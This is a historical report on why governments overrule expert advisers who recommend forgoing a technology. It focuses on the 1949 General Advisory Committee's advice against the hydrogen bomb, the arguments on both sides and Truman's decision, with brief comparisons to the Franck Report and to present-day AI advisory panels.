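# When expert advisers recommend forgoing a powerful technology, and why they are overruled

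## Expert advisers and the decision to forgo a technology

Governments and companies often ask scientists and engineers for advice before committing to a powerful new technology. Most of that advice is about how to pursue the technology well. Occasionally the experts say that nobody should pursue it, and the government or company goes ahead anyway. The best documented case is the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb.

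On 29 and 30 October 1949, two months after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, the General Advisory Committee (GAC) of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) met in Washington. The AEC, the five-member civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme, had asked whether to give high priority to developing a bomb powered by fusing light atoms. The bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 were fission bombs, which split heavy atoms; the proposed weapon, then known as the Super, would be hundreds of times as powerful. Eight of the nine members attended (the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe). The General Advisory Committee (1949) told the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, that none of the eight would endorse the proposal. On 31 January 1950, President Harry Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the AEC would continue its work on all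 atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb".

Governments can overrule expert advisers because advisers only advise. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title now states that the function of advisory committees "should be advisory only" and leaves the decision to the responsible official. This does not explain why a government asks for expert advice and then does what the advisers recommended against, when at other times it takes similar advice.

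In this report, an advisory body is a group of experts who are formally asked for a recommendation but have no power to decide. Forgoing a technology means deciding not to develop or deploy it although it looks feasible, which is different from postponing it or limiting its use. Decision-makers overrule their advisers when they have received the advice and take the course the advisers recommended against, whether or not that decision is wrong.

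### How formal advice works

The U.S. Congress created the GAC through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The president appointed its nine members from civilian life, normally for six years, to advise the AEC on "scientific and technical matters". They chose their own chairman, who in 1949 was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They had to meet at least four times a year, but Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) pointed out in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* that the Act contains no rule on how the committee should get its information or pick its issues. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel (1974), in *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, judged that it was the government's most influential scientific committee for several years after the war.

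The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) worked closer to the president. Dwight Eisenhower created the post of presidential science adviser in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and the adviser chaired PSAC. Its eighteen scientists and engineers served staggered four-year terms, met in Washington for two days a month and supervised panels that included several hundred more. PSAC was supposed to give the president a check on his own agencies' recommendations, which Primack and von Hippel say were sometimes self-serving. It depended on the president's support, and in 1973 Richard Nixon accepted the members' pro forma resignations and did not replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017).

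In another chapter of the same book, *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (1974), Primack and von Hippel explain why a president who already employs many experts would still want outside advisers. Information moving up a bureaucracy passes through many people who can remove parts of it, few of whom have anything to add. Advisers whose careers do not depend on how officials receive their advice can bypass this process. Their example of the system at its best is PSAC's report on pesticides. After Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* appeared in 1962, a nine-member panel spent eight months hearing from the Department of Agriculture, the manufacturers and Carson herself, and recommended that the government aim to end the use of persistent toxic pesticides. John F. Kennedy released the report in May 1963 and said he had already asked the agencies to carry it out. Acceptance was still limited.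 While the panel was sitting, the Department of Agriculture went ahead with spraying Norfolk, Virginia, over the panel's vigorous objections, and it took outside campaigners about another decade to curb commercial misuse.

Officials shape the advice they get by choosing who gives it. They must often rely on an adviser's political as well as technical judgement, so they tend to pick people who share their politics. Primack and von Hippel write that presidents routinely chose their science advisers this way. PSAC's members shared Eisenhower's and Kennedy's interest in a nuclear test ban, and helped both men resist alarming forecasts from Pentagon and AEC experts. In March 2026, the White House named the first 13 members of PSAC's present-day counterpart, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Almost all were current or former heads of technology companies and one was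 a university scientist, as Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. David Sacks, its co-chair, said the council's recommendations would ensure that America "leads—and wins" in artificial intelligence. A council with that membership and purpose is unlikely to recommend forgoing many technologies.

The wording of the question matters too. The GAC's legal remit was technical, but in October 1949 the AEC asked it whether to start an "all-out" effort at once, a question physics alone cannot answer. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk describes how governments expect a scientific committee to be both neutral about values and useful, even though useful advice requires a view on what counts as harm and which kind of mistake would be worse. Experts who recommend against a technology have chosen usefulness over neutrality,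 so their opponents can say that the committee has strayed outside science.

The governments behind today's international panels on AI have mostly chosen to keep them neutral. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of its scientific panel on AI, member states asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and excluded military uses from the panel's scope. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members from a list recommended by the Secretary-General. In their first report, which the United Nations (2026) released in July, the members warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Their terms allow such a warning but do not let them tell a government to stop. The International AI Safety Report, written by another group of independent experts, also contains no specific policy recommendations,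 according to the Australian Government's page on the *International AI safety report 2026*.

An advisory body that is free to make recommendations is seldom the only source of advice. Before writing its 1949 report, the GAC heard from the State Department's Counsellor, the AEC's intelligence staff, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other officers. The report then went to the AEC's commissioners, who sent the president their own memorandum (Lilienthal, 1949, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) gave the military view to the Secretary of Defense in late November. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* also lists the State Department, the National Security Council and the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as participants. By the time Truman gave Lilienthal his decision, the GAC's report was one of several papers, and the report he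 cited came from a special committee of the National Security Council, according to the archive's description of his letter, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). In the same letter, he told the AEC to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible and left the scale and pace of the work to the AEC and the Department of Defense together.

### Four different recommendations

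Experts who oppose a technology may be recommending any of four things, and people who retell the story later often run them together.

Expert advisers may recommend unconditional renunciation, meaning that their country should never build the weapon, whatever its rivals do. Six of the eight members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (GAC) recommended this for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, favored conditional renunciation, in which a country builds the weapon only if its rivals do. They wanted the United States to invite other nations into a joint pledge. Advisers may also recommend postponement, as some American scientists did in 1952 when they proposed delaying the first hydrogen bomb test. Or they may accept that the weapon will exist and advise against using it.

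Whether a president has overruled his advisers depends on what they meant by forgoing the technology. A president who builds it after waiting the agreed period has followed advice to postpone, and one who builds it after his offer of a pledge is refused has followed advice to renounce conditionally. Truman did neither, and said in his statement that the work would go on "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". Fermi and Rabi also hoped for an agreement, but they would have held off while seeking one.

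The standard example of "build but do not use" dates from June 1945, when the fission bomb was almost ready. Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, advised the War Department against a surprise attack on Japan. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they argued that such an attack would destroy the trust needed for any international control of nuclear weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States might still use it on Japan afterward, they wrote, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum.

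The Franck Report also addressed the objection that Congress and taxpayers would want something for their money. The country held large stocks of poison gas that it did not use, and polls suggested that the public approved of this restraint. People could understand that a weapon is sometimes "made ready only for use in extreme emergency". For readers who thought international control hopeless, the report added that if an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should delay its start for as long as possible to build a bigger lead, and that even a demonstration might then be a mistake. The report therefore contains both advice against use and advice to postpone, depending on the prospects for an agreement.

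Franck carried the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was out of town, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton attached a covering note complaining that Franck's group had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. The government already had its own advisory body, the Interim Committee, which had favoured using the bomb without warning on 1 June. The committee's scientific panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence wrote in its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee concurred on 21 June, according to the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical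 Information (OSTI).

Strictly speaking, nobody overruled Franck's group. The scientists had formed their committee themselves, and the man they addressed their report to may never have read it. The government did consult an official panel, and it followed that panel's advice.

The panel members also disclaimed any "special competence" in political, social and military problems. This was in keeping with an instruction from earlier in the war, when Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy at all. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) considers this instruction a large mistake, because much of the most insightful thinking about atomic policy came from the scientists, and the government could have commissioned their views without having to follow them. Four years after the panel's disclaimer, Oppenheimer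 and Fermi were both on the GAC, and neither confined himself to physics.

### Why rivalry makes restraint hard

Suppose two countries could each build a weapon that both would prefer not to exist. Neither can see clearly what the other is doing, and for each, the worst outcome is that only the other has the weapon. So each has a reason to start work as insurance. Each then hears rumours of the other's work and concludes that it was right to worry.

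The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in November 1949 that Soviet possession of a thermonuclear weapon without American possession "would be intolerable".

Fear of a rival can lead a country to pursue a technology even when the rival is nowhere near success. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls helped to start the British bomb programme with a memorandum arguing that the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another. Asked later why he had not kept quiet, Frisch said that there was a war on and the idea was "reasonably obvious", so some German scientists had very probably had it too. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said afterwards that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would never come close. Ord, who quotes both men, still thinks the race was reasonable on the evidence they had, though he notes that signs of the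 American work slightly sped up the German programme.

The fear would weaken if each party could verify that the other was keeping to a limit, because a country that can count on early warning of cheating has less reason to build first. In 1945, Franck and colleagues reasoned that other nations would dread nuclear war as much as Americans did, so only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of an agreement. Since no country could stake its existence on another's signature, they suggested rationing uranium ore or keeping an exact account of every pound mined.

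Without verification, much depends on whether one side's restraint affects what the other side does. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* summarises two positions on this. Opponents of the Super held that the United States could not persuade anyone else to forgo it without forgoing it first. Its advocates replied that the Soviet Union would build it in time anyway, so American restraint would at best be a deliberate decision to become a second-class power. The two sides also disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. The GAC's members thought that a large stock of fission bombs would be an adequate answer to a Soviet Super, whereas the Joint Chiefs thought that coming second would be intolerable. Someone who accepts the GAC's view on that point can recommend restraint without trusting the Soviet government.

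### Which cases can be compared

Studying only cases where advisers were overruled could not show why they lose, since any factor common to those cases might be just as common where they win. This report therefore compares the hydrogen bomb with cases of both kinds that meet three conditions. The recommendation must be on record, so that the comparison does not depend on what advisers later remembered opposing. The technology must have looked feasible, because forgoing something that will not work is no sacrifice; the GAC itself gave the Super better than even odds within five years. Finally, there must be an identifiable decision, with a date and a person or body that made it.

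Several episodes pass this test, including the British atomic bomb, missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, the American supersonic airliner, biological weapons, and some recent disputes inside AI companies. They are not a random sample, because governments and companies keep better records of some disagreements than of others. The advisers sometimes won. The United States gave up its supersonic airliner and its biological weapons, and it gave up the weapons despite its rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had earlier made the hydrogen bomb seem unavoidable.

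## The 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb

A fission bomb needs uranium 235 or plutonium, which are scarce and expensive to produce. Its size also has a practical limit, because too much of either material in one place starts to react by itself. The Super would have drawn most of its energy from deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes up about one part in five thousand of ordinary hydrogen. Deuterium nuclei release energy when they fuse, but they fuse only at hundreds of millions of degrees. The designers planned to reach that temperature by exploding a fission bomb beside the deuterium as a "match", the word used in the memorandum that Lilienthal sent to Truman in November 1949.

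Physicists at Los Alamos had worried since 1944 that the deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Their remedy was to add tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily and could set off the deuterium. But only nuclear reactors could make tritium in quantity, and making it would reduce the amount of plutonium they produced. Every Super would therefore leave the United States with fewer fission bombs.

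The hydrogen bomb was attractive because its main fuel was cheap. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that physicists during the war expected deuterium to cost cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for the explosive in a fission bomb. Once the reaction had started, doubling the deuterium would double the size of the explosion.

In 1949 nobody knew how to ignite a hydrogen bomb. Participants at a 1946 conference at Los Alamos had concluded that the "Super", as the bomb was then called, would probably work, but little work followed. Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned longest for the weapon, later recalled that only three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months.

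### What the AEC asked

The Soviet test ended this slow pace. Physicists had predicted that the Soviets would have an atomic bomb about five years after Hiroshima, but officials in Washington were shocked when an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific in September 1949. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, proposed "an intensive effort to get ahead with the super". Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez flew to Washington to press for a reactor that could make the tritium. Lilienthal, who found their enthusiasm distasteful, arranged a special meeting of the GAC.

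Sumner Pike, the AEC's acting chairman, made the formal request, which was broader than the Super's advocates would have liked. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the AEC, Pike asked what work the AEC might curtail or stop and what more it should do for the country's defence. On the Super, he asked whether the United States would use such a weapon if it had one, whether one Super would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs, and what the project would require in scientists, plants and money.

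Critics could fairly say that the members were no experts on war or diplomacy, but not that they had raised the subject uninvited.

### The weekend of the meeting

On Friday 28 October, most of the members gathered early to hear the diplomat George Kennan on the Soviet Union and the physicist Hans Bethe on the Super's technical problems. The military leaders came on Saturday morning, and General Omar Bradley, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the committee that the Super's main value would be psychological.

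The members were still divided that afternoon. In his diary, which Galison and Bernstein quote, Lilienthal recorded that James Conant, the chemist who was president of Harvard, was flatly against the weapon on moral grounds. Hartley Rowe, an engineer, agreed with him: "We built one Frankenstein." Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories, saw no moral difference between a weapon and a more powerful one, but Conant replied that there were grades of morality. Rabi was completely on the other side. Fermi thought they had to explore the weapon and build it, and that doing so would leave open whether to use it.

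By Sunday all eight opposed an all-out effort. They agreed on the outline of a report in the morning, discussed it with the commissioners for two hours, and finished drafting by about three in the afternoon.

### What the committee recommended

The report begins with fission bombs, and the committee wanted more of them. The members were dissatisfied with how much fissionable material the country was producing. They asked the AEC to give high priority to studying new plants and the use of low-grade ores, and not to dismiss any project merely because it was expensive. They also asked for more work on tactical atomic weapons, for use against armies in the field.

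They even supported a version of the reactor that Lawrence and Alvarez wanted, but suggested that the Argonne laboratory design it. The reactor would supply neutrons for several purposes, including making plutonium and tritium. A majority added that the AEC and its contractors should understand that such reactors were not a step toward the Super.

Some of the tritium would go into the "booster", which the committee strongly favoured if tests planned for 1951 went well. A booster is a fission bomb containing a small amount of deuterium and tritium. The fission explosion makes these fuse, and the fusion releases fast neutrons, which make the fission explosion more efficient. So the members were willing to study fusion and to use it in a weapon, but the booster was not clearly separate from the Super. In 1944 Oppenheimer had described it as a way of moving by experiment from the fission bomb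 to the Super.

The General Advisory Committee's technical assessment of the Super was guarded but fairly hopeful. Only exploding a device would show whether its design worked, and it might take many tests to find a workable design or to rule one out. Even so, the members put the chance of success within five years at better than even, given "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem". Critics later accused Oppenheimer of giving a falsely gloomy assessment to stop a weapon he disliked, but the estimate makes that hard to believe. As *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* points out, it could hardly have been more positive given what anyone knew in 1949.

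Oppenheimer reviewed the report in 1954, at the hearing that led the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to withdraw his security clearance. In the AEC's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), he said the real reason for the recommendation was that "we did not like the weapon", rather than infeasibility or cost. He acknowledged that the members might have judged differently if they had had the technical ideas of later years.

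A Super light enough for an aircraft would damage hundreds of square miles, and a ship or submarine could carry one of any size. The committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy more or less area per dollar than fission bombs. It was confident only that a small Super would never be an economical substitute for them.

All eight hoped the world could avoid these weapons and agreed that it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort to develop them. They wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement, which could name deuterium as the fuel and describe the destruction the weapon would cause without mentioning tritium or the method of ignition.

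### Two ways of renouncing the Super

The report had two opinions attached. Conant wrote the majority opinion, which favoured unconditional renunciation, and Oppenheimer, Rowe, Buckley, the metallurgist Cyril Smith and the physicist Lee DuBridge signed it with him. Fermi and Rabi wrote the minority opinion, which favoured conditional renunciation.

Conant's group argued that the hydrogen bomb's danger to mankind "wholly outweigh[s] any military advantage", and that if the Soviet Union ever used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with fission bombs.

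Their text is less absolute than its reputation suggests, and could be read as calling for either a permanent ban or a long postponement. They wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", and in the next sentence that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of one "until the present climate of world opinion changes". When five of the committee's members returned to Washington on 7 November, Lilienthal asked them whether a decision not to proceed would be irrevocable. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, found the discussion no clearer than the report.

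Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language but recommended a less rigid policy. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to propose the joint pledge and, at the same time, tell the world that the United States thought it wrong to begin developing such a weapon.

The pledge would need no inspectors, because a country could not be sure a Super worked without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that other countries could detect the preparations or the test from outside. The United States had just detected the much smaller Soviet fission explosion in this way. The AEC's commissioners, who were split over whether to build the Super, also told Truman they expected to be able to detect a first Soviet test of one.

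The detectors could not pick up the research before a test. A country could do years of calculation and engineering in secret and break the pledge only at the end. The United States would then start late on a project that the AEC thought would take at least three years. Fermi and Rabi relied on the stock of fission bombs to cover that gap, as Conant's group did.

Fermi and Rabi did not write down what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused the pledge. Hewlett and Duncan presume that the two men would reluctantly have favoured development. But if fission bombs were an adequate answer to a Soviet Super, it is hard to see why a Soviet refusal should change American policy. Conant's group never explained why it would not at least ask for a pledge. Galison and Bernstein count the two groups' failure to answer each other among the report's serious faults. Officials therefore had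 little help from either group in choosing between the two positions.

### How well the arguments hold up

Both groups called the Super a weapon of genocide, or nearly one. They reasoned that a small Super made no economic sense, so the only reason to build the weapon was to devastate a vast area with a single bomb. Hardly any military target was that large, so using a Super would mean deciding to kill a great many civilians.

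This is a strong argument against using the weapon, but many supporters wanted it mainly as a deterrent and hoped never to use it. Fermi and Rabi tried to answer this by arguing that the bomb's mere existence, and even the knowledge of how to make it, would endanger humanity. But they were still willing to deter the Soviet Union with fission bombs, which could also destroy cities. Buckley had already raised this difficulty on the Saturday, and Senator Brien McMahon pressed it on Truman in November.

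DuBridge gave the best reply to the charge of inconsistency in a letter to Lilienthal on 5 December. He argued that opposing the Super did not require believing that the fission bomb was moral and the Super immoral, because a great step forward in weapons of terror could only worsen the country's moral position, whatever it was. This answers the charge, but it also gives up the claim that the Super belonged to a wholly different category.

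The committee had less evidence for its alarm about radioactivity. Conant's group feared global effects from only a few explosions, and Lilienthal and the other commissioners told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. The commissioners were still waiting for even a tentative answer about this risk when they wrote.

The argument from world opinion was also mostly conjecture. Conant's group thought that reasonable people everywhere would see an American Super as an intolerable threat, and that owning one would therefore hurt the United States. Gordon Dean, another commissioner, feared that giving it up might shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe. Neither had evidence about what foreigners would think of a weapon they had not heard of. DuBridge, who saw no reason to expect more from a bigger bomb than from the fission bomb, could at least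 point to recent experience. The American monopoly on the fission bomb had not made the Soviet Union give way to American demands, and the end of that monopoly had not destabilized the United States.

### DuBridge's calculation

In his letter, DuBridge used arithmetic to check the claim that fission bombs were enough. Galison and Bernstein set out his reasoning. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, and the area grows with the square of the distance, so area grows as energy to the power of two-thirds. A Super with 1,000 times the energy of a fission bomb would reach ten times as far and destroy 100 times the area.

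Few targets would need all of that area. DuBridge judged that for any realistic target about thirty fission bombs would do the job just as well. He then worked out what a Super would cost in fission bombs:

- Its fissionable material would be enough for four fission bombs.
- Its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced the material for another four.

One Super thus cost as much as eight fission bombs and destroyed as much area as thirty, which made it a little under four times cheaper for the area destroyed. After allowing for the extra time and effort of developing it, DuBridge concluded that it was only two to three times cheaper.

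The result depends heavily on the figure of thirty. By the same method, if a target needed the full 100 bombs, the Super would cost about a twelfth as much as the bombs, before adding the extra costs. Anyone who expected to attack very large cities, or who doubted that bombers would hit their targets, had reason to put the figure higher than DuBridge did.

He admitted that one bomb would be easier to deliver than thirty, but thought it would need an aircraft escort of about the same size. Delivery by ship would favour the Soviet Union, because it had far fewer important port cities than the United States.

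Other estimates were, if anything, less favourable to the Super. Paul Fine, who worked on weapons for the AEC, found that Supers would destroy little more area than the fission bombs that the same materials and plants could have produced, unless the Supers were very large. He also estimated that making the tritium for tests by 1952 might require $150 million worth of new reactors. The commissioners had told Truman in November that Supers might not add much to the area the country could destroy by 1956.

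The military half of the committee's case was reasonably sound on the figures of the time, but it did not address Bradley's point that the Super's value was psychological. People may fear one large bomb more than thirty smaller ones that would do the same damage, and governments may act on that fear. The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the charge of genocide. If thirty fission bombs can destroy a city as thoroughly as one Super, a country that stockpiles fission bombs already has the power that horrified the committee. Fermi's answer, in a letter of his own that December, was that fission bombs allow more choice. A country could use them selectively, whereas the Super's special advantage was in wrecking heavy structures over a large area, and few targets were suitable for that.

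### Restraint as an example

Conant's group saw renouncing the hydrogen bomb as "a unique opportunity of providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". They also argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own. That is plausible, but it does not mean that American restraint would stop the Soviet Union.

Over a private lunch on the Saturday, Oppenheimer made the stronger claim to Alvarez that the Soviet Union would build the bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. He explained in his Atomic Energy Commission testimony that the Soviet atomic programme had been largely imitative, so it had seemed natural to expect the same of work on fusion. That was a guess about Soviet intentions. There was less doubt about Soviet ability, since the commissioners believed that Soviet scientists knew the general ideas and could develop a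 bomb about as quickly as Americans could. By 1954 Oppenheimer thought that the United States probably could not have prevented them from doing so.

In the same testimony, he offered a better argument than some of those in the report. The members had wanted to avoid a race for the Super, even if the United States could stay a couple of years ahead, because America was "infinitely more vulnerable" to such weapons and much less likely to use them first. On this view, the United States had more to lose than the Soviet Union if both countries had the bomb. The commissioners made a related point when they warned Truman about delivery by ship or boat. Neither of the committee's two opinions mentions this vulnerability. An appeal to American self-interest might have carried more weight with officials than an appeal to the hopes of mankind.

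### How the committee reached its view

Some of these gaps come from haste. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, doubted that the committee could reach any conclusions in a long weekend and suggested a panel that would spend several weeks on the issues. Lilienthal prepared a statement proposing such a panel, but the committee still reported that Sunday. A few weeks of study might have strengthened or removed several of its claims, such as the one about the effect on world opinion.

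Historians also point to Conant's influence. Early in October, he had told Oppenheimer that the country would build the Super "over my dead body". On the Monday after the meeting, Lilienthal telephoned to congratulate Conant, believing that the committee might well have favoured the weapon without his unswerving opposition. Rabi and DuBridge later confirmed that Conant had led the opposition.

Oppenheimer was among those who changed their position. On 21 October he wrote to Conant that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed an opinion that nobody should ever produce it. He later told an interviewer that Conant had refused to accept the hydrogen bomb and had expected a firm stand to win approval from groups such as the churches. He also suggested that it had been a mistake to go along.

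Oppenheimer's position changed less between the two dates than it appears. In the October letter, he already feared that Congress and the military would treat the Super "as the way to save the country and the peace", and he doubted that anyone could deliver it except by ox cart. He opposed a headlong commitment on both dates, but by the second he no longer supported research.

The whole committee had supported that research. Fermi, who had opposed the Super in September 1945, urged the AEC to work on it in early 1947, and the members accepted a slow programme for more than two years. In October 1949 they did not explain why they wanted to end it. Galison and Bernstein observe that when others demanded a crash programme, the committee in effect recommended no programme. The members could have opposed the crash programme and continued to support the slow one, which would have been easier to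 defend to people who remembered their earlier advice.

Glenn Seaborg, the one absent member, might have proposed something of the kind. Before leaving for Sweden, he wrote to Oppenheimer on 14 October that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the Super but had been "unable to come to the conclusion that we should not". He added that he would need to hear some good arguments before he could find the courage to recommend against it. Seaborg later said he had worded the letter mildly to persuade Oppenheimer.

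Hewlett and Duncan could not establish whether Oppenheimer discussed the letter with the committee. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he at first said in 1954 that he did not recall it. Galison and Bernstein doubt that such weak support would have changed anyone's mind at the meeting. But the letter meant that the committee was unanimous only among the eight members present.

Those eight had a chance to reconsider at their regular meeting on 2 and 3 December. Oppenheimer told the commissioners afterwards that no member wished to change the views in the October report, and the committee sent several supporting papers. Rowe argued that the public would take the Super for an absolute weapon and feel falsely secure.

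In his paper, Buckley still opposed an all-out effort, but he did not think the United States should publicly renounce research on fusion weapons. He wanted the best available scientists to carefully study the Super's design, delivery and effects, so that the government could decide "without accepting the severe penalties of an hysterical all-out development". This position was closer to the slow programme of 1947 than to the unconditional renunciation he had signed five weeks earlier.

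## Why Truman approved the hydrogen bomb

The AEC usually decided questions about new weapons itself, after consulting the Department of Defense. In November 1949 its five commissioners thought the Super was too important to decide on themselves, so they referred the question to Truman, but they could not agree on what to advise him. In the memorandum Lilienthal sent on 9 November, three of them (Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth) recommended against developing the bomb "at this time". Dean and Strauss wanted Truman first to approach the Soviet government through secret diplomatic channels about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed or looked unlikely to work soon, they wanted the United States to develop the Super, provided the military agreed, and to announce that it was doing so.

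The commissioners split three to two, but they disagreed less than that suggests. Dean and Strauss were willing to try diplomacy, and Smyth, who opposed developing the bomb, wrote that if new negotiations failed, the president might need to make an early review of any decision not to proceed. Lilienthal's objection was more fundamental, because he thought Americans already saw atomic weapons as a cheap and easy solution to their security problems and that the Super would reinforce that belief. Dean thought it a mistake to renounce a weapon before anyone had properly judged its military value.

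Strauss and Smyth also debated the matter on a sheet of paper that Galison and Bernstein found among Strauss's papers, with Strauss writing the questions and Smyth the answers. Smyth answered that the Soviet Union could make a Super and that it was reasonable to assume it might try. When Strauss asked whether the United States could then afford not to have one, Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked in return whether the country could afford the international situation it had helped to create. Strauss labelled the page an oversimplification on Smyth's part.

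### The campaign for the Super

By the time the commissioners wrote to Truman, the Super's supporters had been pressing their case for a month. Strauss had shown his October proposal to Senator McMahon, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and to Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to the president. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found that in mid-October, before the GAC had met, Truman sent word back through Souers encouraging Strauss to press for an early decision.

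Lawrence and Alvarez had lunch with McMahon on 10 October. They told him that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading authority on light elements, and that a country unable to match American production of fission bombs had every incentive to get the Super first. They said that for the first time they were afraid of America losing a war. None of this was evidence that a Soviet programme existed, but a week later McMahon warned the AEC that there was "reason to fear" that the Soviet Union had given the Super top priority. Teller made a similar case in an open letter at Los Alamos. He wrote that if the Soviet Union demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". He also talked to members of McMahon's committee.

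Rabi later regretted that the GAC's members had gone home straight after their October meeting, and he complained that the scientists who favored the bomb had broken the rules by lobbying. Galison and Bernstein point out that those scientists could fairly reply that Oppenheimer was lobbying too, and that he had an official channel to the government that they lacked.

McMahon gave the fullest reply to the GAC in a letter of 21 November 1949, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He began with what he saw as a basic inconsistency in the case against the Super. Its opponents said that it differed in kind from a fission bomb, but also that fission bombs would be an adequate reply to it. He argued that there was no reason to single out the Super if it could do no more than existing weapons, and that its military value was obvious if it could do far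 more.

He also could see no "moral dividing line" between destroying 1,000 square miles with one large Super and destroying the same area with fission bombs, which by his figures would take 143 of them. He asked whether a weapon became immoral because it did in an hour what others did in weeks, and he reminded Truman that conventional bombing had killed more people in Hamburg and Tokyo than the fission bomb had at Hiroshima.

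This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the use of fission bombs on cities, but it compares attacks that do equal damage, and a country with Supers could do much more damage than before. McMahon relied on that difference in his military case. He wrote that half a dozen Supers would free hundreds of fission bombs for use against air and naval bases, and that an attacker could inflict, within hours or days, several times the punishment Germany suffered in the whole war. He therefore treated the Super as new when discussing its usefulness but not when discussing its morality, which is the reverse of the GAC's inconsistency.

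McMahon admitted that few targets were big enough for a Super. Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad about 110, so by his own figures about 17 fission bombs would be enough for Moscow. He answered by listing other targets, including fleets, armies, oil fields and strings of airstrips, and by arguing that a Super could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target. That margin for error applies only to the largest bombs. A bomb that destroys 1,000 square miles has a radius of destruction of about 18 miles, but one that destroys 150 square miles, McMahon's example of a smaller Super, has a radius of only about seven.

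His most damaging point was that the Super's opponents had been inconsistent. The AEC's weapons programme, drawn up more than a year earlier, had projected a Super by about 1958, and nobody in authority had protested. Now that the Soviet Union had caught up three years early, the same people wanted to slow down or stop. He also dismissed the joint pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. The United States had insisted since 1946 on strict international controls for atomic weapons, and he thought it would be strange to accept "a mere paper pledge" for a worse weapon. He added that if the United States were far behind, it would gain little from learning through a test that the Soviet Union nearly had the Super.

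In the briefer *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) recommended developing the bomb at the highest priority, subject to the views of the Defense and State Departments. The letter omits the secret approach to Moscow that he and Dean had proposed two weeks earlier. Historians usually quote his remark that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds, but he also had new evidence against one of the GAC's more alarming claims. Studies the commissioners had requested now suggested that it would take many hundreds of Supers, not ten, to pollute the atmosphere dangerously.

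### Secrecy and the Joint Chiefs

On 1 November a senator mentioned the Super on television, but nobody seemed to notice until the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 18 November. Truman responded by forbidding government employees and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public. Bundy writes that Truman wanted to decide before there was a public debate.

The GAC's members appear to have obeyed the order to keep silent, but it did not apply to private citizens or members of Congress. In late January, the financier Bernard Baruch, Senators Tom Connally and Kenneth Wherry, and the chemist Harold Urey publicly called for the bomb. Urey warned that if the Soviet Union alone had the weapon, it would probably demand surrender.

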